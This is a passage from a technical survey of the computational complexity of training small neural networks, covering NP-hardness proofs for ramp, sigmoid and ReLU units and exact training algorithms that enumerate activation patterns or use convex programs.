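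DasGupta and colleagues called Sontag's functions "extremely artificial" and did not expect anyone to use them. But their existence means that being smooth and roughly S-shaped is not enough to make training hard, so a hardness proof has to use a more specific property of the unit.

### The ramp

The unit that DasGupta and colleagues analysed is a ramp, which was common in hardware implementations:

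$$s(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z < 0 \\ z & 0 \le z \le 1 \\ 1 & z > 1. \end{cases}$$

DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag studied a network with two hidden ramp (piecewise-linear) units and a threshold output unit. They proved that deciding whether some choice of weights makes this network fit a given set of binary data is NP-complete when the input dimension can grow.

The reduction again starts from set splitting, this time with exactly three elements in every subset. It uses the same points as before, with the origin and the subsets' indicator vectors labeled positive and the unit vectors labeled negative. If a split exists, some choice of weights gives both hidden units whole-number inputs at every data point. A ramp unit then outputs only 0 or 1, as a threshold unit would, so the earlier solution works.

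The converse needs more care. Suppose the output unit returns 1 when $s(u)+s(v)<\tfrac12$, where $u$ and $v$ are the sums that the two hidden units receive. With threshold units, the positive region would be a quadrant bounded by two hyperplanes. With ramps it consists of the points where

$$u<\tfrac12, \qquad v<\tfrac12, \qquad u+v<\tfrac12 .$$

The third condition cuts off the corner of the quadrant. In general, after rescaling, the positive region is the intersection of the half-spaces $a\cdot x>-\theta_1$, $b\cdot x>-\theta_2$ and $(a+b)\cdot x>-\theta_3$. Each $\theta_i$ is positive because the origin is a positive point.

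Each element's unit vector lies outside at least one of these half-spaces. An element goes in $S_1$ if the first half-space excludes its vector and in $S_2$ if the second does, or in either part if both do. Some elements may be left over because only the third half-space excludes their vectors, and a split into three parts would not solve the original problem.

DasGupta and colleagues used a reduction to 2-SAT, the easy version of satisfiability with two literals per clause, to show that the leftover elements can always be divided between the other two parts. This also follows directly from the weights. A leftover element has $a_i+b_i\le-\theta_3$, so at least one of its two weights is negative. It goes in $S_1$ if $a_i\le 0$ and in $S_2$ otherwise. Suppose one of the given subsets now lies entirely within $S_1$. If it contains an original member of $S_1$, its $a_i$ sum to at most $-\theta_1$.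 If it contains only leftovers, its values of $a_i+b_i$ sum to at most $-\theta_3$. Either way, its indicator vector falls outside one of the half-spaces, which contradicts its being a positive point. The same reasoning applies to $S_2$.

The network can also produce positive regions of other shapes. DasGupta and colleagues excluded these by adding nine points in five new coordinates. Three of these coordinates hold Blum and Rivest's cube, and the other two hold a square with positive points at one pair of opposite corners and negative points at the other pair. The input dimension is therefore the number of elements plus five.

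Loading stays hard even if every weight has to be $-2$, $-1$ or $1$, so the difficulty does not come from finding very precise weights. The input dimension does grow in the hard instances. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag noted in the conference version, *On a Learnability Question Associated to Neural Networks with Continuous Activations* (1994), that for fixed $d$ and any fixed number of ramp units, loading takes time polynomial in $n$. They considered this a very easy consequence of Megiddo's work on separating points with hyperplanes, which applies because a ramp changes its behaviour only at two parallel hyperplanes. The reduction cannot show whether the exponent of $n$ has to grow with $d$, because its data are binary.

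### The standard sigmoid

DasGupta and colleagues conjectured that loading is also NP-complete for the standard sigmoid, but their proof did not extend to it. The first results for sigmoids added restrictions. Höffgen (1993), in *Computational limitations on training sigmoid neural networks*, proved hardness for fitting labels strictly between 0 and 1 when, for example, every parameter must be binary. Šíma (1996), in *Backpropagation Is Not Efficient*, allowed real weights but constrained the output unit, for instance by fixing its threshold at zero.

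Jones (1997), in *The computational intractability of training sigmoidal neural networks*, studied approximate interpolation, where the network outputs a real number that must be close to each label. The network has two hidden sigmoidal units, both nondecreasing with bounded slope, and a linear output. Jones showed that it is NP-hard to find weights whose largest error at any data point is within $1/10$ of the smallest possible. The proof builds on Blum and Rivest's reduction, so the input dimension again grows with the size of the set-splitting instance.

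A guarantee about the largest error is much more demanding than one about the average. In *On the infeasibility of training neural networks with small squared errors*, Vu observed that Jones's theorem implies a gap of only $1/(10\sqrt{n})$ in root-mean-square error, or 0.001 for 10,000 points, because a single point may account for all of the error. Vu proved that, for networks with two hidden sigmoids and positive output weights, it is NP-hard to come within some fixed constant of the best root-mean-square error, where the constant does not depend on the number of points.

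Vu's proof starts from the fact that splitting even close to the maximum number of subsets is NP-hard. Every element, with one possible exception, belongs to at most ten subsets. In the version for threshold units, a misclassified unit vector can therefore leave at most ten subsets unsplit, so a network with few errors gives a nearly optimal split. Vu lets $d$ grow in all of the proofs. For more than two hidden units, the gap also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, which Vu suspected was a weakness of the method.

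Neither theorem settles the classification problem that Blum and Rivest had asked about, where the network only has to put each point on the correct side of a threshold. Hammer (1998), in *Training a Sigmoidal Network is Difficult*, proved this problem NP-hard under two conditions. At every data point, the weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs must differ from the output threshold by at least $\varepsilon$, a constant below $\tfrac12$. The two output weights must also have absolute value at most $B$, a constant with $B\ge2$.

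Together these conditions prevent the network from separating the points by tiny differences in the sigmoids' tails. Between a positive and a negative point, $f$ must change by at least $2\varepsilon$, so some hidden unit's output must change by at least $\varepsilon/B$, which is 0.05 when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $B=2$.

The reduction works when the positive region has a single convex boundary, because a set-splitting solution can then be read from the signs of the weights. But two sigmoids can also produce an S-shaped boundary. Hammer needed the conditions because, without them, the two shapes may differ only slightly, and only in a bounded area. To rule out the S-shape, Hammer added points at a distance that depends on $B$ and $\varepsilon$.

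Both constants are reasonable in practice, and the result also holds for tanh, a rescaled sigmoid that runs from $-1$ to $1$. Each set-splitting element still has its own coordinate, so the theorem requires the input dimension to grow. Hammer left open whether the problem is in NP, since nothing limits the precision of the hidden units' weights.

### A single sigmoid

With one sigmoid and realizable data, training is easy. If every label lies strictly between 0 and 1, inverting the sigmoid turns each data point into a linear equation,

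$$w\cdot x+b=\ln\frac{y}{1-y},$$

and solving the equations gives the weights. As with one threshold unit, the hard case is noisy data.

Hush (1999), in *Training a Sigmoidal Node Is Hard*, proved that nearly minimising the sum of absolute errors is NP-hard for one sigmoidal unit. Šíma (2002), in *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard*, proved the corresponding result for squared error, the loss that backpropagation normally minimises. The theorem covers a family of bounded units that includes the standard sigmoid and the ramp. For a unit with outputs between 0 and 1, a completely wrong prediction has a squared error of 1, and it is NP-hard to find weights whose total squared error is within that amount of the infimum, the value that the error can approach but may never reach.

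Averaged over the data set, the gap is $5/(12d)$, or about 0.004 for 100 inputs. It shrinks as the dimension grows, so the theorem does not exclude an efficient algorithm that always gets within a fixed amount, such as 0.01, of the best average error. The theorem also does not apply to fixed dimension, because it treats the number of inputs as variable.

Šíma concluded that backpropagation appears to be inefficient even for one neuron. *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1995) had already given more direct evidence about gradient methods, showing that the squared error of one standard sigmoid can have a number of local minima that grows exponentially with $d$. Gradient descent can get stuck in any of these minima, but some other algorithm might avoid them. Šíma's theorem applies to every polynomial-time algorithm, assuming P ≠ NP. Hush cautioned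 that results of this kind don't rule out randomised methods that succeed with high probability, and saw the results as a reason to study such methods.

### Classifying most of the points

Ben-David and Bartlett (2002), in *Hardness results for neural network approximation problems*, showed that training can remain hard even when a few misclassified points are acceptable. They considered networks with one hidden layer of a fixed number $k$ of threshold units and a threshold output. Even if some network of this kind classifies every point correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that misclassifies less than a fraction $c/k^3$ of them, for some constant $c$. They proved a similar result for squared error when the output unit is a sigmoid.

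The fraction depends on the output unit. Kuhlmann notes in *Hardness Results for General Two-Layer Neural Networks* that it is $c/k$ when this unit computes AND. Kuhlmann proved a related bound for networks whose output unit may compute parity, which is 1 when an odd number of hidden units are active.

These proofs start from graph colouring problems that are hard even to approximate. In Kuhlmann's version, the aim is to colour the vertices with two colours so that as many edges as possible have ends of different colours. Finding a colouring within a factor of $1/34$ of the best is NP-hard. Each edge becomes a small group of data points, and if its ends have the same colour, the network misclassifies at least one of them. Additional points keep all but two of the hidden units from helping. A larger network needs more additional points for every edge, so one error becomes a smaller fraction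 of the data. The dimension grows with the number of vertices while $k$ stays fixed, so these bounds, too, do not apply to low-dimensional data.

DasGupta and Hammer (2005), in *On approximate learning by multi-layered feedforward circuits*, later calculated explicit values of these fractions for two hidden units, and they are small. With ramps, it is NP-hard to get within a relative error of $1/2380$ of the largest possible number of correctly classified points. For sigmoids whose outputs must stay away from the decision threshold, the fraction is $1/2244$. Both results are consistent with an algorithm that always achieves 99.9% of the best possible number.

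### The position in 2002 and the ReLU

By 2002, the effect of input dimension on the loading problem was clear for some units but not for others. The table shows what was known for networks with two hidden units and a threshold output.

| Hidden units | Fixed dimension | Growing dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | polynomial in $n$ | NP-complete |
| Ramp | polynomial in $n$ | NP-complete |
| Standard sigmoid | no general time bound known | NP-hard with Hammer's conditions |
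| Sontag's artificial functions | trivial | trivial |

The standard sigmoid is hard to analyse even in low dimension, because it curves everywhere and has no hyperplanes where its behaviour changes. As late as 2005, DasGupta and Hammer wrote that training a fixed sigmoid network was known only to be decidable, meaning that some algorithm eventually finishes. Even that result assumed Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials.

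When ReLUs replaced sigmoids in practice, none of these hardness theorems carried over directly. The closest is the one for ramps, since a ramp is the difference of two ReLUs:

$$s(z)=[z]_+-[z-1]_+ .$$

Four ReLUs can therefore reproduce two ramps, but if their weights vary independently, they can also compute functions that no pair of ramps can, and one of these might fit the data even when the sets have no split. Šíma's theorem for a single unit requires bounded outputs, so it does not apply to ReLUs, whose outputs can be arbitrarily large.

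Several papers credited Blum and Rivest with showing that training ReLUs is NP-hard, although their result was for threshold units. According to *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018), it is not clear that this result implies hardness for ReLUs, so the ReLU case needed separate proofs.

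## Training by enumeration: polynomial time when the dimension is fixed

In 2016, Arora and colleagues published an exact training algorithm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It finds the weights that minimize any convex loss, such as squared error, on both realizable and noisy data. When the input dimension $d$ and the number of hidden units $k$ are fixed, its running time is polynomial in the number of training examples $n$.

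### Guessing where each unit is active

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, and standard algorithms can find one efficiently, even under linear inequality constraints. The training loss of a ReLU network is not a convex function of the weights, because each unit switches between two formulas. At a data point $x$, unit $j$ is either active and contributes $a_j(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$, or inactive and contributes nothing. If we fix the signs $a_j$ and which points activate each unit, every prediction is linear in the weights, and the loss becomes convex.

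The algorithm tries every possibility:

1. Choose a sign $a_j$, either $+1$ or $-1$, for each of the $k$ units.
2. Choose a dichotomy of the data for each unit, and let $A_j$ be the set of points that activate unit $j$.
3. Find the weights and biases that solve the convex problem

$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\Big(\sum_{j:\, i\in A_j} a_j(w_j\cdot x_i+b_j),\; y_i\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} w_j\cdot x_i+b_j\ge 0 & \text{if } i\in A_j\\ w_j\cdot x_i+b_j\le 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

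4. Repeat for all combinations of signs and dichotomies, and keep the weights with the lowest loss.

Froese and colleagues state this version. The pseudocode of Arora and colleagues mistakenly adds up a separate loss for each unit, even though the loss depends on the units' combined output.

The inequalities in step 3 guarantee that each unit is active on the guessed points, so every solution is a network whose actual loss equals the calculated loss. (A point on a unit's hyperplane can count as active or inactive, because both formulas give zero there.) The algorithm also tries the signs and dichotomies of the best network, so the lowest loss it finds is the true minimum.

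For example, take the earlier data set with points $x=0,1,2$ and labels $0,1,0$, and a single ReLU. A line has six dichotomies of these points, and with a plus sign they give the following results:

| Active points | Best outputs at 0, 1, 2 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.8 |
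| all | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 |

With a minus sign the error is at least 1, so the algorithm returns the known minimum of $2/3$. Leaving out the inequalities would give a wrong answer in the fourth row. The line $y=x$ fits the two active points perfectly, and the formula uses an output of 0 at the third point, $x=2$, which gives a total error of zero. But a ReLU with those weights outputs 2 there.

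### Counting the dichotomies

There are $2^n$ ways to divide $n$ points into two sets, but hyperplanes can produce only a small share of them when $d$ is small. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of them. The number of dichotomies is then

$$D(n,d)=2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

To see why, start with $n-1$ points and add one more. Each dichotomy of the old points extends to either one or two dichotomies of the whole set. It extends to two exactly when some hyperplane that produces it passes through the new point, because a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Hyperplanes through a fixed point have one degree of freedom fewer, and they divide the other $n-1$ points in as many ways as hyperplanes divide $n-1$ points in $d-1$ dimensions. Therefore

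$$D(n,d)=D(n-1,d)+D(n-1,d-1).$$

This is the rule of Pascal's triangle, and the formula follows from the starting values $D(1,d)=D(n,0)=2$.

For the four corners of a square, the formula gives $2(1+3+3)=14$ of the 16 possible labellings. The two missing ones are the XOR labellings, which put diagonally opposite corners in the same class. For 100 points in the plane there are 9,902 dichotomies, which a computer can list almost instantly. In ten dimensions there are about $3.5\times10^{13}$, a tiny fraction of the $2^{100}\approx1.3\times10^{30}$ labellings but far too many to solve a convex problem for each. Points that are not in general position have fewer dichotomies, so the formula is then an upper bound.

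Arora and colleagues used the simpler figure $2\binom{n}{d}$, which gives 12 for the square instead of 14. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2023) called this figure imprecise in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*. The error does not affect the running time, because the looser bound $n^d$ is correct for every $d\ge2$. For $d=1$, Arora and colleagues describe a separate algorithm, which guesses where the network's output changes slope by choosing pairs of neighbouring data points that the changes fall between.

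Brand and colleagues also found a gap in the argument. The algorithm has to list the dichotomies, but a bound on their number does not provide a way to list them. They filled the gap with a procedure inspired by Megiddo's work on separating points with hyperplanes. It tries every small selection of data points that could determine a separating hyperplane, and so lists every dichotomy in time $n^{O(d)}$, where $O(d)$ is at most a constant times $d$. The data points need not be in general position.

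### The running time and its dependence on the number of units

There are $2^k$ choices of signs and at most $n^d$ dichotomies for each of the $k$ units. Each combination leads to a convex problem with $k(d+1)$ unknowns and $nk$ inequalities, which takes polynomial time. The total is

$$2^k\, n^{dk}\,\mathrm{poly}(n,d,k).$$

For 100 points in the plane, enumeration solves 19,804 convex problems to train one ReLU and about $3.9\times10^8$ to train two. In ten dimensions, training two ReLUs takes about $5\times10^{27}$. Training is therefore in XP with respect to $d$ when $k$ is fixed. Froese and colleagues later showed that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to $d$ even for one ReLU.

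The number of units also appears in the exponent. Arora and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could run in time polynomial in both $n$ and $k$ for fixed $d$. Froese and Hertrich later showed that no such algorithm exists, assuming P ≠ NP, by proving hardness for two-dimensional data when $k$ can grow.

The same approach works for some related problems. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, Dey and Lan, 2018) proved that exact fitting takes polynomial time in fixed dimension for a network with two hidden ReLUs and a ReLU output unit. *Deep-ICE* (He, Miao and Little, 2025) minimises the number of misclassified points, a non-convex loss, in time $O(n^{dk+1})$. The algorithm also handles maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. It gives provably optimal answers on small data sets. For larger ones, they first shrink the data with a heuristic, which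 makes the computation feasible but loses the guarantee of optimality.

### Losses that tolerate outliers

A squared error grows quickly with distance, so one badly wrong label can pull the whole network towards it. Losses of the form $|\hat y-y|^p$ with $p<1$ grow ever more slowly as the error increases, which makes them less sensitive to outliers. Froese and colleagues extended the enumeration algorithm to these losses, and to every other loss that is a concave function of the absolute error. (A function is concave if its negative is convex.)

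With such a loss, the problem in step 3 is no longer convex and can have many local minima. But if a concave function is bounded from below on a region with flat sides and at least one corner, it reaches its minimum at a corner. A computer can therefore find the minimum by checking all the corners.

The loss at a data point is concave in the weights only as long as the error there does not change sign, because the loss has a downward cusp at zero error. Froese and colleagues therefore cut the region of allowed weights along the $n$ hyperplanes where the error at some data point is zero. The total loss is concave within each piece, so the best weights lie at a corner of one of the pieces.

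A corner is the solution of $k(d+1)$ independent linear equations, one for each unknown. There are only $nk+n$ equations to choose from: $nk$ hold when a data point lies on a unit's hyperplane, and $n$ hold when the network fits a data point exactly. The algorithm tries every selection of $k(d+1)$ equations, solves them and checks that the solution satisfies the inequalities. It does not need to enumerate the possible patterns of error signs, of which there may be $2^n$.

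There are at most $(nk)^{O(dk)}$ selections, and the total running time is $2^k(nk)^{O(dk)}\,\mathrm{poly}(n,d,k)$. The problem is still in XP, but the exponent is larger. For one ReLU and 100 points in the plane, each of the 19,804 guesses requires checking about 1.3 million selections of three equations, whereas in the convex case each guess requires solving one convex problem.

### One convex program for all the dichotomies

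The enumeration algorithm solves a separate problem for every combination of dichotomies. In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020), Pilanci and Ergen showed that a single convex problem is enough if the network is wide and the training objective includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights:

$$\text{squared error}+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\|w_j\|^2+a_j^2\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant, and $a_j$ may be any real number. There are no separate biases, but adding a constant input of 1 to every data point has the same effect as including them, as Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) note in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*.

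A unit with a positive output weight $a$ contributes $a[w\cdot x]_+=[u\cdot x]_+$, where $u=aw$. Many pairs $(a,w)$ give the same $u$, and the penalty is smallest when $a=\|w\|=\sqrt{\|u\|}$. The unit then adds $\beta\|u\|$ to the penalty. If two units with positive output weights have the same dichotomy, we can replace them with one unit whose vector is the sum of theirs. The network's output on the data stays the same, and the penalty does not increase, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. An optimal network therefore needs at most two vectors for each dichotomy, $u_i$ for units with positive output weights and $v_i$ for units with negative output weights.

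Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the data points, and let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each point that dichotomy $i$ makes active and a 0 for each other point. The convex program is

$$\min_{u_i,\,v_i}\ \frac12\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_iX(u_i-v_i)-y\Big\|^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(\|u_i\|+\|v_i\|\big),$$

where $P$ is the number of dichotomies, and linear inequalities keep each $u_i$ and $v_i$ consistent with its dichotomy. The penalty tends to make most of the vectors zero. Each remaining vector becomes one hidden unit, and some optimal solution has at most $n+1$ of them. Let $k^*$ be the number of non-zero vectors in an optimal solution. If the network has $k\ge k^*$ units, the program's minimum equals that of the original training problem.

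The number of units no longer appears in the exponent. Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time by $O(d^3r^3(n/r)^{3r})$, where $r$ is the rank of $X$, the dimension of the span of the data points. The rank is at most $d$, or $d+1$ with the constant input. But the program has two vectors of unknowns for every dichotomy, so its size still grows exponentially with the rank. For 100 points in ten dimensions, with biases, it has about $7.7\times10^{14}$ unknowns.

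Pilanci and Ergen point out that the filters of convolutional networks, which process images in small patches, often have only nine inputs. But even with $r=9$ and $n=1000$, the factor $(n/r)^{3r}$ exceeds $10^{55}$.

The program also cannot replace the enumeration algorithm for small networks, because the equality may fail when $k<k^*$. For this reason, Froese and colleagues considered the program's implications for computational complexity limited. Pilanci and Ergen wrote that the exponential dependence on $d$ cannot be improved unless P = NP, even for two units. This claim is too strong for the same reason as the similar remark by Arora and colleagues. In addition, the hardness proof that Pilanci and Ergen cite, by Boob and colleagues, is for a network with two hidden units, not the wide networks that the convex program trains.

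### Sampling the dichotomies

To make the program manageable, Pilanci and Ergen suggested using only some of the dichotomies. They draw random vectors $g$, record which data points satisfy $g\cdot x\ge0$ for each one, and solve the program with the resulting dichotomies. This worked very well in their experiments, often better than backpropagation, but they gave no bound on how far the result could be from the optimum.

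Bai and colleagues proved that, for small probabilities $\psi$ and $\xi$, if at least $2\,(n+1+\log(1/\psi))/\xi$ dichotomies are sampled, then with probability at least $1-\xi$, one further random dichotomy has at most a $\psi$ chance of lowering the loss. For $n=100$ and $\psi=\xi=0.1$, about 2,070 samples are enough, whatever the dimension. But the theorem does not directly bound the distance to the optimum, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that applying it repeatedly shows the result to be nearly optimal. Each repetition adds to the chance of an improvement, though, so the argument covers a moderate number of extra samples, not all $3.5\times10^{13}$ dichotomies in ten dimensions. A dichotomy that only a narrow range of directions produces might hardly ever be sampled, yet greatly affect the loss.

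Kim and Pilanci (2024) bound the loss itself in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*. They assume that the coordinates of the data are independent and Gaussian, that $n/d$ equals a constant $c\ge1$, and that $d$ is sufficiently large. With high probability, the minimum of the sampled program is at most $C\sqrt{\log 2n}$ times the true minimum, for some constant $C$. The network needs at least $\max\{k^*, 320(\sqrt c+1)^2\log(n/\delta)\}$ units, where $\delta$ is a small constant, and half as many sampled dichotomies are enough. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in $n$, $d$ and $k$.

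This avoids the exponential dependence on dimension but gives a much weaker guarantee. For 1000 points, $\sqrt{\log 2n}$ is about 2.8, so the objective could be several times its minimum. If the dimension is also 1000, the formula requires more than 8,800 units. In practice, sampling seems to do much better. In one experiment by Kim and Pilanci with 300 points in ten dimensions, the full program would have had about $30^{10}\approx6\times10^{14}$ variables, yet about 30 units were enough to optimise the objective well.

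Researchers still sample dichotomies in recent applications. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) does so and cites a result by Mishkin and colleagues that, under mild conditions, the sampled program has the same optimum as the full problem. The two optima can match only if the sample contains all the dichotomies that some optimal network uses.

Another approach is to restrict the network so that most weights are zero. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this allows far fewer dichotomies, which can make solving the exact program feasible. If each unit may use only two of ten inputs, for example, there are 45 possible pairs, and 100 points have at most 9,902 dichotomies for each pair. The total is below 450,000, compared with $3.5\times10^{13}$ without the restriction.

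### Deeper networks of constant size

Arora and colleagues expected that networks with two or more hidden layers would be much harder to train exactly. In such networks, the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, so guessing which units are active does not make the predictions linear in the weights. For squared error, Brand and colleagues solved the case where every hidden unit sends its output to only one other unit. The network can have any number of layers and outputs, and can mix ReLUs with linear units.

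Their algorithm first removes the products of weights. As in a network with one hidden layer, any positive factor on a unit's outgoing connection can move inside the unit. Repeating this from the last layer back to the first turns every weight between two units into $1$ or $-1$. The algorithm then tries all combinations of these signs.

It then guesses where each unit is active, one layer at a time. For a first-layer unit, this means choosing a dichotomy, as before. A later unit receives a piecewise linear function of the input, so a single hyperplane may not separate the points that activate it from the others. The algorithm groups the data points by which earlier units they activate. Within a group, all the earlier units are linear in the input, so the later unit again divides the points with a hyperplane. With $s$ earlier units, there are at most $2^s$ groups, and the algorithm tries every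 way of choosing one dichotomy for each group. After these guesses, only the first-layer weights and the biases are unknown, and finding them is a convex problem.

For a network with $m$ hidden and output units in total, the running time is $n^{O(d\,m\,2^m)}$ times a polynomial in the number of bits in the data. This is polynomial for every fixed $d$ and $m$, but the exponent grows exponentially with $m$.

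The condition on the connections rules out most standard designs, such as fully connected networks with two hidden layers, where each unit in the first layer feeds every unit in the second. If a unit has two outgoing connections, moving a factor inside it can generally turn only one of the two weights into $1$ or $-1$, so a product of unknown weights remains.

Brand and colleagues get around this by replacing each unit that has several outgoing connections with copies that have one outgoing connection each, starting from the last hidden layer. The new network has the same depth and can compute everything the old one could, so its lowest training error is at least as low. A network with two hidden layers of three units and one output grows from six hidden units to twelve, because each first-layer unit becomes three. Including the output, $m=13$, and $m\,2^m$ is about 106,000. The exponent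 of $n$ is then of the order of $106{,}000\,d$, so the algorithm is unusable in practice even though it runs in polynomial time for fixed $d$.

The copies may also end up with different weights, and then the result does not correspond to any network of the original design. Brand and colleagues compare this to improper learning and warn that the larger network may predict new data less well. They leave open whether the original networks can be trained in polynomial time when $d$ and the number of units are fixed and some hidden units feed several others. They also ask whether their results extend to losses other than squared error.

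## One ReLU with noisy labels and two with perfect ones, 2018 to 2021

In the autumn of 2018, four groups posted proofs that training very small ReLU networks is NP-hard. As with threshold units, a single ReLU is easy to train on realizable data but hard to train on noisy data, and two ReLUs are hard to train even on realizable data.

### A linear program for one ReLU

If a single ReLU fits the data exactly, the labels already show where it is active. A positive label requires the unit to be active and its weighted sum to equal the label. A label of zero only requires the sum not to be positive. Manurangsi and Reichman, in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, therefore replace the training problem with linear constraints:

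$$w\cdot x_i+b=y_i \ \text{ if } y_i>0, \qquad w\cdot x_i+b\le 0 \ \text{ if } y_i=0 .$$

A single ReLU cannot fit a negative label exactly unless its output weight is $-1$. In that case, the first step is to flip the signs of all the labels. Linear programming then finds the weights, or proves that none exist, in time polynomial in both $n$ and $d$. For the points $0,1,2$ with labels $0,1,0$, the constraints are $b\le0$, $w+b=1$ and $2w+b\le0$. The first two give $w\ge1$, so $2w+b=w+1$ is at least 2, which contradicts the third.

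### Which points to give up on

With noisy data, the labels no longer determine where the best unit is active. At a point $x$ with label $y$, the squared error is $([z]_+-y)^2$, where $z=w\cdot x+b$. This is convex in $z$ when $y\le0$ but not when $y>0$, because then the error equals $y^2$ for every $z\le0$, falls to zero at $z=y$ and then rises.

Once a point's weighted sum is negative, the ReLU is flat, so making the sum more negative does not change the error on that point. Training can therefore give up on the point and choose weights that fit the others better. Dey, Wang and Xie (2018), in *An Approximation Algorithm for training One-Node ReLU Neural Network*, split the training problem into choosing which positively labelled points to give up on and then solving a convex problem for the weights. All the difficulty is in the first step, since $m$ such points have $2^m$ subsets. Realizable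 data does not need this step, because a perfect fit cannot give up on any positively labelled point.

Dey and colleagues' proof of NP-hardness uses pairs of points that force a choice of sign for each weight. For each coordinate $j$, the unit vector $e_j$ and its negative, $-e_j$, both have the label 1. A unit without a bias computes the sums $w_j$ and $-w_j$ at these points, so at most one of them is positive. The pair's total error is at least 1, and it is exactly 1 only if $w_j$ is $1$ or $-1$. With $p$ pairs, there are $2^p$ equally good ways to choose the signs.

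Another point tests whether the signs solve a version of the subset sum problem. Given non-negative integers $a_1,\dots,a_p$ with total $A>0$, the problem is to find signs $w_j=\pm1$ such that $\sum_j a_jw_j=A/2$. The point is $(a_1,\dots,a_p)$, with label $A/2$. A further point, $(2a_1,\dots,2a_p)$, has label $A$, and the unit can fit both points only if the bias $b$ is zero. The origin has label $-10p$, so a positive bias would add more error than it could remove. The total error is always at least $p+100p^2$, and some weights reach this bound if and only if suitable signs exist.

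Subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large, because a standard algorithm solves it quickly for small numbers by tabulating the possible sums. This proof therefore leaves open whether one ReLU is hard to train on data with simple coordinates.

### The reduction from set cover

Goel and colleagues settled this with a proof that first appeared in Manurangsi and Reichman's paper. The proof starts from set cover, the problem of deciding whether some $t$ of $M$ given subsets together contain every element. For example, if the elements are villages and each subset contains the villages that one possible clinic could serve, the problem is to decide whether $t$ clinics can serve every village.

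The data have $M+2$ coordinates. There is one weight $w_T$ for each subset $T$, and there are two extra weights, $c$ and $s$. Let $\eta=0.01/M^2$. Each of the following conditions stands for one data point, with a 1 in the coordinate of every weight inside the brackets and the right-hand side as its label:

- $[c+\sum_{T\ni u}w_T]_+=0$ for each element $u$, where the sum runs over the subsets that contain $u$
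- $[s+w_T]_+=\eta$ for each subset $T$
- $[c]_+=1$ and $[s]_+=\eta$.

The target for the total squared error is $t\eta^2$.

Suppose $t$ subsets cover all the elements. Set $c=1$, $s=\eta$, $w_T=-1$ for the chosen subsets and $w_T=0$ for the others. Every element's sum is at most $1-1=0$, as its label requires. The only errors are at the points of the chosen subsets, where the output is 0 instead of $\eta$, so the total is $t\eta^2$. Here is the calculation for the subsets $A=\{1,2\}$, $B=\{2,3\}$ and $C=\{3,4\}$, when $A$ and $C$ are chosen:

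| Data point | Weighted sum | Output | Label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| element 1 | $c+w_A=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| element 2 | $c+w_A+w_B=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| element 3 | $c+w_B+w_C=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| element 4 | $c+w_C=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| subset $A$ | $s+w_A=\eta-1$ | 0 | $\eta$ | $\eta^2$ |
| subset $B$ | $s+w_B=\eta$ | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | 0 |
| subset $C$ | $s+w_C=\eta-1$ | 0 | $\eta$ | $\eta^2$ |
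| first extra point | $c=1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| second extra point | $s=\eta$ | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | 0 |

Setting $w_C=0$ would reduce the error by $\eta^2$ but leave elements 3 and 4 uncovered. The output at each of their points would be 1, and each point would add about 810,000 times that much error.

For the other direction, suppose some weights have a total error of at most $t\eta^2$. We can assume $t\le M$, so the total error is at most $0.0001$ and no single output is off by more than $0.01$. Therefore $c\ge0.99$. The second extra point similarly gives $s\le\eta(1+\sqrt M)\le0.02/M$. Choose every subset $T$ with $s+w_T\le0$. The output at each chosen subset's point is 0, which adds $\eta^2$ to the error, so at most $t$ subsets are chosen.

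These subsets also cover every element. If an element belonged to none of them, all the weights $w_T$ in its sum would be greater than $-s$. Together they could lower the sum by at most $0.02$, so the output would be at least $0.97$ instead of 0, and the error would far exceed the target.

The proof depends on the flat part of the error. Failing to fit a subset's point adds $\eta^2$ to the error whether $w_T$ is $-\eta$ or $-1$, so choosing half of one subset and half of another does not reduce the error. If the unit were linear, $w_T=-1$ would add 1, and finding the best weights would be an ordinary least squares problem, which is easy to solve.

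Biases don't affect the result. Every data point has a 1 in exactly one of the two extra coordinates, so a bias $b$ has the same effect as adding $b$ to both $c$ and $s$. An output weight of $-1$ doesn't help either, because the error at the first extra point alone would then be at least 1. All the coordinates are 0 or 1, so one ReLU is hard to train even on binary inputs.

Since choosing the points to give up on is hard, Dey and colleagues also looked for a fast method that chooses reasonably well. Their simplest version gives up on all positive labels below some cutoff, solves a convex problem and tries every possible cutoff. Suppose $y$ is the largest label given up under the best weights. The minimum error is then at least $y^2$, and giving up on the smaller labels as well adds at most $y^2$ per label. The resulting error is therefore at most $n$ times the minimum. Allowing up to $r$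 separate choices improves the factor to $n/r$, but requires solving about $n^r$ convex problems.

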